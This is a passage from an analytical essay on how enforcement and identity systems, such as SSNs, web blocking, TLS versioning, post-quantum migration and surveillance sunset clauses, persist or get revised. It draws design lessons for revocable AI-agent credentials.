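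A federal advisory committee warned against a universal identifier in 1973, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limited when government agencies could demand Social Security numbers. But the act exempted systems that required the number before 1975, and it largely did not restrict private companies. In 1976, Congress gave states wider permission to use the number.

### A filter for the worst images

In June 2004 the telephone company BT introduced a system, widely known as Cleanfeed, to block images of child sexual abuse. It used a list of web addresses compiled by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. BT's network first diverted any traffic going to a computer that hosted a listed page. A second machine then compared the exact address with the list, so that it could block the illegal page without blocking innocent pages on the same computer. Other British internet providers adopted similar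 systems, partly because a minister said in 2006 that he expected them to.

The filter had side effects even in its original use. In December 2008 the charity added a Wikipedia article to its blocklist because the article showed a controversial album cover. Several providers then sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few machines. Thousands of people now appeared to come from a handful of addresses, so Wikipedia could not block one vandal without blocking many others. The charity removed the page from its list after four days.

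On 28 July 2011, at the request of film studios, the High Court ruled that BT should use the technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge, Richard Arnold, set out the detailed order in October. BT objected, although it was able to block the site. It estimated the initial cost at around £5,000, which the judge considered modest. Courts later ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, sites selling counterfeit luxury goods in 2014, and illegal streams of live football in 2017.

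To block Newzbin2, the court used a power over internet providers that Parliament had approved in 2003, before Cleanfeed existed. It did not add the site to the charity's list, which still covered child abuse images. Another High Court judge had already found the site's previous operator liable for copyright infringement, and many people would see the block as enforcing the law against a site that had moved abroad to avoid it. But people who supported the filter in 2004 because nobody defends child abuse images had also unknowingly helped make copyright cheaper to enforce.

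### Rules, thresholds and powers

The cases suggest that asking whether an enforcement system "locks in norms" runs together things that last in different ways.

| What may last | How it tends to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about whom or what to exclude | Quickly, once those in charge want something else | Iranian banks: out in 2012, back in 2016, out again in 2018 |
| A threshold | The number stays put while its effect drifts | $10,000 in cash |
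| A power to watch or exclude | It gains uses that its builders did not plan | British web blocking |

Unlike a locked-in rule, which keeps applying the same value, a locked-in power can serve one value this year and its opposite the next. Arthur's model explains why people keep using the same hub, but it does not predict what a government will do with that hub.

Adding a use has usually been easier than removing one, and building costs help to explain why. Suppose a blocking system costs £1 million to build and £5,000 to extend to another site. A film studio that would gain £50,000 from blocking one site could not have justified building the system, but it has good reason to ask for an extension. The public debate about building the system focused on its first use, which was valuable enough to justify £1 million. Each later use only has to justify £5,000 and may get much less public attention.

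When a use is removed, everyone who relies on it has to find a replacement. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, printed Social Security numbers on its cards for decades. In 2015 Congress ordered the numbers removed and provided $320 million to pay for it, and Medicare mailed new cards to about 60 million people between 2018 and 2019. The change did not end the numbers' role in the government's records.

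Other withdrawals went further. Britain passed a law for identity cards in 2006, backed by a national register. The parties that won power in 2010 had promised to scrap it, and by February 2011 officials had destroyed the hard drives that held the data. Only about 15,000 people had cards. In the United States, a law that took effect in 2021 required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them. Reporting began in January 2024, but FinCEN suspended it for American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) noted that banks had hoped the database would help them check their customers.

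Both registers were young, and few organisations depended on them yet. Arthur's model would predict that such systems are easiest to abandon before others build on them. Unlike the scattered victims of many enforcement systems, the millions of businesses that disliked the American register knew exactly what it required of them. FinCEN also dropped two plans for wider reporting before they began. It withdrew one on virtual currency in October 2026 (MLex's *Proposed virtual currency reporting rules withdrawn by US FinCEN*) and another in November that would have cut a record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). These are weaker counterexamples, because stopping an expansion before it starts is much easier than undoing one.

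A firm enough law can also end one use of a mature system. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and the Census Bureau helped the government locate Japanese Americans. The suspension lapsed in 1947, and since then the law has generally kept individual answers from the police and the tax authorities. The bureau had its own reason to defend that rule, because people who fear the police may not answer honestly.

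Powers sometimes shrink, and it is hard to say how often they grow, because historians rarely study databases that nobody repurposes.

### What a revocable credential could become

A system of agent credentials would have both features that Farrell and Newman describe. Its logs would show what agents did and for whom, and its revocation list would be a chokepoint. Its designers may intend it only to stop fraud, but once thousands of shops check the list automatically, a registry could block agents for other reasons just by adding them to it. A court could order the registry to revoke agents that help people find pirated films, and a government could demand the same for agents run from a country under sanctions.

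Whoever runs the list may remove someone without being ordered to. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks without a court order, after it began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Both companies now offer schemes for recognising AI shopping agents, so a similar decision could block an organisation's agents as well as its donations.

These histories partly support Hadfield's view that a society can build the machinery first and choose the rules later. SWIFT's founders set no policy on Iran or Ukraine, and later governments could apply their own. But leaving values open in the design does not let everybody choose them later. Whoever had authority over the hub often made the later decisions, in one case secretly and in another against the wishes of the governments where the hub was based.

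They also change what critics of early building should worry about most. A legislature can fix a bad ground for revocation with a short amendment. Removing a general power to revoke is much harder once police, banks and copyright owners rely on it. Someone reviewing a credential scheme should therefore spend less time on the first list of offences and more on who can add to it and what the system will be able to do when they try.

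Some limits can be technical. If a registry never receives data on which shops an agent visits, no one can subpoena that data from it. Similarly, American subpoenas could no longer reach SWIFT's European messages after it changed where it stored them. Short-lived credentials are a weaker limit because the issuer can still refuse to renew them. Having several issuers helps only if shops accept credentials from more than one and no single government can give orders to every issuer.

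Legal limits matter because a credential that can stop a faulty agent can usually stop an unpopular one too. A statute could restrict revocation to listed grounds and require the registry to publish every order it receives. It could also forbid shops and agencies to use an agent's number for any other purpose, without exempting those that had already started. An exemption of that kind did much to weaken the Privacy Act. Any dollar threshold in the rules also needs attention, because inflation lowers its real value. If a law made shops report every agent purchase above $1,000, three per cent annual inflation would halve the real threshold in about 23 years, and shops would then be reporting much smaller purchases.

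## Whether planned revision works in practice

A legislature could keep that threshold from shrinking by tying it to inflation in the original law, so that the number rises every year without anyone having to campaign for it. Engineers and legislators have also planned for change from the start with spare data fields, replaceable encryption and laws that expire. In the two-period example, building early was worthwhile only if revision was likely enough to work, and the record of these methods gives some idea of how likely that is.

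### A version number that nobody could raise

Web browsers encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS. Its designers expected to improve it, so they numbered its versions and included a way for two computers to agree on which one to use. As Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, the browser first sends the number of the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version that both support. TLS 1.2 has the internal number 3.3. If a future browser offered 3.8, a server that supported only TLS 1.2 should reply with 3.3, and the two would then use TLS 1.2.

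Some servers disconnected when a browser offered a version number they didn't recognise. Their programmers had no way to notice the fault, because the servers worked with every version then in use. When browser makers introduced TLS 1.2, they worked around these servers by retrying with an older version whenever a connection failed. But an attacker on the network could deliberately make connections fail until an up-to-date browser and server fell back to SSL 3.0, a protocol from the 1990s. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that could reveal information sent over SSL 3.0. The retries exposed most of the web to this attack, even though hardly anyone used SSL 3.0 by choice.

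By mid-2016 engineers had nearly finished TLS 1.3 and assumed that server owners had fixed the fault, but many measurements showed that over 3 per cent of servers still disconnected. The engineers therefore gave up on using the version number to signal TLS 1.3. A browser with TLS 1.3 now gives its version as TLS 1.2 and lists the versions it actually supports in an extension, an optional field that older servers ignore.

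Servers accepted this, but many connections still failed in early 2017. Companies and mobile networks often place inspection equipment between their users and the web. Its makers had tested it against the traffic they saw, which had looked much the same for 20 years. TLS 1.3 left out a few fields that had long served no purpose, and some of the equipment broke any connection that lacked them.

The engineers' second remedy was to put the useless fields back, so that TLS 1.3 looked like TLS 1.2 to the equipment. The table shows the share of connections that succeeded. The third row comes from Rescorla (2017), *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, and the others come from Sullivan.

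| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 as first designed | TLS 1.3 in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, February 2017 | 98.3% | 92.3% | |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, February 2017 | 97.8% | 96.1% | |
| Firefox test version, late 2017 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Chrome, later in 2017 | 98.6% | | 98.8% |

Rescorla's test is the most careful of these, because about 161,000 copies of Firefox each tried all three versions in random order. The original design failed 1.3 percentage points more often than TLS 1.2. The disguise removed this gap, which was far too large to be chance. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, a message from October 2017, put the extra failures at almost nothing for Facebook, about 1.5 per cent for Firefox and about 3.4 per cent for Chrome. At Chrome's rate, an update would break about one connection in 30, and the browser maker would probably lose users to a competitor.

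Some faults remained even with the disguise. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, reported that the web page for controlling certain Canon printers stopped working. The printers' software used the number 40 for an experimental feature, and TLS 1.3 used the same number for an essential field. Canon planned an update, but few people update their printers, so the engineers changed the field's number in TLS 1.3.

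The revision then succeeded quickly. Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for all users in the spring of 2018, and its share of connections to Cloudflare's websites rose from 0.06 per cent in December to between 5 and 6 per cent within months. According to the IETF, people used TLS 1.3 more in the five months after its publication than they had used TLS 1.2 in its first five years. But Cloudflare's servers had been ready since 2016, so the faulty equipment delayed the revision by about a year and a half.

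An agent credential could easily fail in the same way, even if its designers left room for a third status between "valid" and "revoked". If no credential uses that status for five years, a programmer can write checkout software that crashes on it and still passes every test. When a law later requires the status, thousands of shops may be unable to process it.

### Sending nonsense on purpose

Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared an unused option in a protocol to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020; RFC 8701) sets out a remedy. It reserves sets of values that will never be assigned a meaning, 16 for most kinds of field. A browser picks some at random and includes them among the options it offers. A correctly built server ignores them, but a faulty one fails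 immediately, while it has few users and its maker can still repair it. The choice is random so that a programmer can't pass the test by making an exception for one value.

GREASE has exposed faults, but only in the parts of a system that it exercises. Sullivan reported that some servers still failed with TLS 1.3 in December 2017 because they could handle unknown numbers in general but not the number 40. Benjamin also warned that carelessly chosen values could help websites recognise individual users.

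Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, published as RFC 9170, drew a broader lesson from several protocols. They argued that good design doesn't keep a protocol changeable, and that only regular use of its flexible parts does. Random values are a substitute for real use, and a limited one. Their cases include:

- Email. Every message depends on header fields, and people keep inventing new ones, so mail software constantly meets fields it doesn't know. Adding another is still easy.
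- Server names in TLS. The designers allowed for several types of name, but engineers only ever standardised one. Software handles the others so inconsistently that engineers have abandoned the option.
- The domain name system. Some servers mishandled an extension mechanism, and for years everyone else worked around them. In 2019 the main operators removed the workaround together, on an agreed date. This restored the mechanism, but it took an enormous effort to organise and left a small number of sites unreachable for most people.
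- SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its first version told devices to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number. They did, and three later versions arrived without much trouble.

SNMP fits poorly with the rule that flexibility has to be exercised, since nobody had rehearsed the change. Thomson and Pauly think the change probably worked because the instruction was so clear and simple. They also assume that people break protocols by mistake. Random values would not stop a payment network that understood a new privacy field from refusing it because it wanted customers' names.

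Enforcement systems also face a problem that GREASE avoids. When a server ignores an option it doesn't know, the browser only gets something older, but a shop can't safely ignore a restriction on an agent. If an unfamiliar field limits the agent to buying food and medicine, a shop that ignores the field will sell the agent anything, while a shop that rejects the whole credential will leave the user without medicine. Website certificates partly solve this by letting whoever adds a field mark it "critical". Older software must then reject the certificate if it can't interpret the field. Agent credentials could do the same, but somebody would have to decide, for each new field, whether ignoring it or rejecting the credential would be worse.

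### Replacing encryption before it breaks

Cryptographers have had plenty of warning that they would need to replace the methods behind most encryption and digital signatures. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break them. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024.

Even so, replacement is slow and expensive. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that moving the US government's priority systems by 2035 would cost $7.1 billion. According to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Federal Agencies Brace for $7.1 Billion Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, a significant part of this would go to replacing systems with the old cryptographic methods built permanently into hardware or firmware. National security systems would cost extra.

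GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) checked whether 24 large federal agencies had taken three preparatory steps: listing the encryption they use, estimating the cost of replacing it, and planning tests. None had fully done so. Many lacked a process for making the list or staff who understood cryptography, and an agency can't replace encryption it hasn't located, however good the new standard is. GAO first reported these findings in a confidential version in September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up since.

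An executive order has meanwhile sped up the government's move to post-quantum cryptography, and in June *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) told agencies how to carry out the order. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the new deadline as 2030, while *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031. New purchases for national security systems must use the new methods from 1 January 2027. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), some equipment that agencies buy today, 32 years after Shor's result, may be impossible to secure later.

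The web moved much faster. By late October 2025, more than half of human traffic through Cloudflare used a quantum-resistant method to agree on encryption keys. A few browser makers and hosting companies could switch it on through automatic updates, so millions of website owners didn't have to act. These companies also depended on the earlier repair, because engineers have added the new methods to TLS 1.3 but not to TLS 1.2.

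Then, at the end of November 2026, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main replacement standards. The company said the method poses no practical threat, but Otto quotes it as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. AI developers had also privately reported discoveries that affect the cryptography now in use. American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies responded by urging everyone to move faster (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat. They stressed the ability to replace a method as much as its strength, since nobody can promise that the next one will last.

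Agent credentials depend on the same kind of mathematics. Web Bot Auth's examples use a 64-byte signature, while the shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as long. If a designer had fixed the signature field at 64 bytes, changing the method would mean changing the format too. A late change also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. An eavesdropper could record what Dana's agent tells a clinic today and store it until a machine can decrypt it.

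### Laws that end unless somebody renews them

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it. Two American surveillance powers show how sunset clauses work when a powerful agency wants to keep the law.

The first, Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, let investigators demand business records. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly used it to collect records of who called whom across much of the American telephone network. The second, Section 702, dates from 2008 and lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. This also picks up messages Americans exchange with those foreigners.

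| | Phone records (Section 215) | Foreign surveillance (Section 702) |
|---|---|---|
| First expiry date | End of 2005 | End of 2012 |
| Extensions up to the end of 2024 | 9 | 5 |
| Of these, for less than four months | 5 | 2 |
| Extensions that changed the rules substantially | 2 (2006 and 2015) | 2 (2018 and 2024) |
| Lapses | About two days in 2015, then for good in March 2020 | None longer than a few hours |
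| Term of the last of these extensions | To 15 March 2020 | To 20 April 2026 |

Half of the 14 extensions were stopgaps that gave Congress a few more weeks or months, and only four changed much. Congress often used renewal to avoid a decision.

The 2015 change was important, however. Edward Snowden's disclosure of the phone records programme two years earlier had given Congress a reason to reform it, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Because the power was about to expire, its supporters couldn't wait for the anger to pass. Congress let it lapse for two days, then ended bulk collection and made the NSA request particular records from telephone companies with a court's approval.

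The final lapse in 2020 is weaker evidence that planned revision works. The NSA had already shut down the narrower programme in early 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to see. A federal oversight board found that the programme had cost $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. Congress extended the power once more anyway, and the power lapsed only because the two houses couldn't agree on a bill. Even then, investigators could keep using it in cases they had already opened.

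Section 702 has been harder to restrict because the agencies consider it far more valuable. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant to search the collection for Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. The law that passed tightened the FBI's internal rules for such searches, but it also required more kinds of companies to help with collection. Sceptics did get the term cut from the original bill's five years to two, which put the expiry date in April 2026. If Congress had missed that date, collection would not have stopped at once, because a court approves it for up to a year at a time and an approval stays in force even if the law expires.

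Expiry can also remove a rule that most people like. The American ban on many semi-automatic rifles ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, although polls showed majority support for it. So a law on agents should put expiry dates on powers, such as the power to revoke for a new reason, but not on protections, such as the right to appeal.

### The EU moves its own deadline

The EU revised rules in its AI Act before they took effect. The Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A second set, for AI built into products that already need safety approval, was due to begin a year later. An amendment postponed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to The National Law Review's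 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The European Commission had proposed the amendment only eight months earlier, so EU law can evidently change quickly. Lawmakers had a practical reason to hurry, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were running late, and a duty that nobody knows how to meet may cost a lot and protect few people.

But the revision mainly served companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European businesses had asked for a two-year pause, while many civil rights groups opposed any delay. The companies knew when their costs would begin, but someone rejected by a faulty hiring system probably doesn't know that the system rejected her, and she now has to wait 16 more months for the Act's protection.

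The same amendment helped one group of victims. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Those victims can usually see what someone has done to them and with what kind of product. As with airbags and crash-test dummies, a legislature moved faster on a harm that people could trace to its cause. An easy amendment procedure does not by itself give the rejected job applicant a way to use it.

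### A specification for agent systems

These cases and the earlier ones suggest what a revisable system for identifying and revoking agents should contain. The table lists each feature, the case that best supports it, and an assessment of how strong that support is.

| Feature | Supporting case | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire within hours or days | Website certificates, whose maximum life fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029 | Good for replacing keys and formats, weak as a limit on the issuer, which can refuse to renew |
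| Several issuers | Symantec's certificates, which Chrome stopped trusting in 2018 and websites replaced with other companies' | Good where everyone already accepts several issuers |
| One body to write the rules and another to revoke | British company law, in which Parliament sets the grounds and a registrar strikes companies off | Some from companies, none from agents |
| Appeals | Courts that restore struck-off companies, and the Wikipedia page unblocked after four days | Some, but none that a small developer could win an appeal in time |
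| Deletion of logs | Britain's identity register, destroyed in 2011 | Good for data that nobody has copied, as old copies of WHOIS show |
| Data fields with version numbers | SNMP's smooth upgrades | Mixed, since TLS had version numbers too |
| Rehearsed changes | GREASE, and southern railways that converted early so that others could learn | Good for formats, none for suspensions or appeals |
| Expiry dates on powers | The phone records reform of 2015 | Mixed, since most renewals changed little |

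The features depend on each other. Short-lived credentials let an issuer introduce a new format within days, but only if shops' software accepts it, which has to be tested beforehand. A registry could issue credentials with unfamiliar version numbers to a few test agents every month and tell shops when their software fails. It could also test the appeal process by suspending a volunteer's agent and timing its reinstatement. Nobody seems to have tried either test, so their value is unknown, but the second would at least show whether the appeal process exists in practice.

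Engineers have already built some of the technology that planned revision needs. Booth and colleagues list standards that NIST is considering, including one for issuing cryptographic identities to running software and another, SCIM, that could create, update and revoke agents' identities across many systems at once. They also ask whether an agent's permissions can change when its situation does, for instance when it gains a new tool. These questions are still open, so the answers are easy to change at this stage.

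The institutional half of planned revision barely exists. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open system in which people run their own agents and share add-ons through a public registry. Using a checklist of 64 functions drawn from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, Ruan found evidence of at most 19 per cent, or between 17 and 30 per cent under different assumptions. OpenClaw had the technical infrastructure but almost nothing to set rules, settle disputes or coordinate the parts. The percentage depends heavily on Parsons's idea of what a society needs, and a software marketplace may not need all of it. The finding about missing institutions is easier to accept because it doesn't require his theory. Ruan argues that people should design institutions now, before habits become fixed. That is plausible, but the study describes one system at one time and can't show that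 early institutions turn out better.

### What it costs to stay changeable

Flexible systems give attackers more options. POODLE succeeded because browsers still accepted an old version of the protocol, and Sullivan found that over 10 per cent of measured sites supported that version three years later. A credential scheme therefore needs a way to retire old formats as well as add new ones, and retiring them will cut off anyone who hasn't updated. Having several issuers also gives attackers more targets. If each of ten issuers has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in is about 10 per cent, and a thief needs to break into only one issuer that shops trust.

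Short-lived credentials make theft less useful but make agents depend more on the issuer. Suppose agents renew their credentials only when they expire, at times spread evenly through the day. A thief who steals a 24-hour credential can use it for 12 hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. But a two-hour outage at the issuer would stop every agent with a one-hour credential, compared with about one in twelve agents with 24-hour credentials.

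Fair procedures take time. If a registry holds a hearing before it suspends an agent, a fraud may run for days, but if it suspends the agent first, it may ruin an honest company. Suspending only the disputed kind of purchase and holding a hearing within a few days would reduce both harms. However, this would require a third status, partial suspension, which a badly written checkout can't process.

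The loss of deterrence is the hardest harm from postponement to measure. A company that spent heavily to meet the AI Act's August 2026 deadline prepared for duties that didn't take effect then, while a competitor that bet on a delay saved its money. Both have now seen a deadline postponed in its last week, so betting on a delay will look better next time. A legislature could protect companies that prepare early by promising not to postpone any duty within a year of its start. In this case, that promise would have required the EU to enforce duties before the standards were ready.
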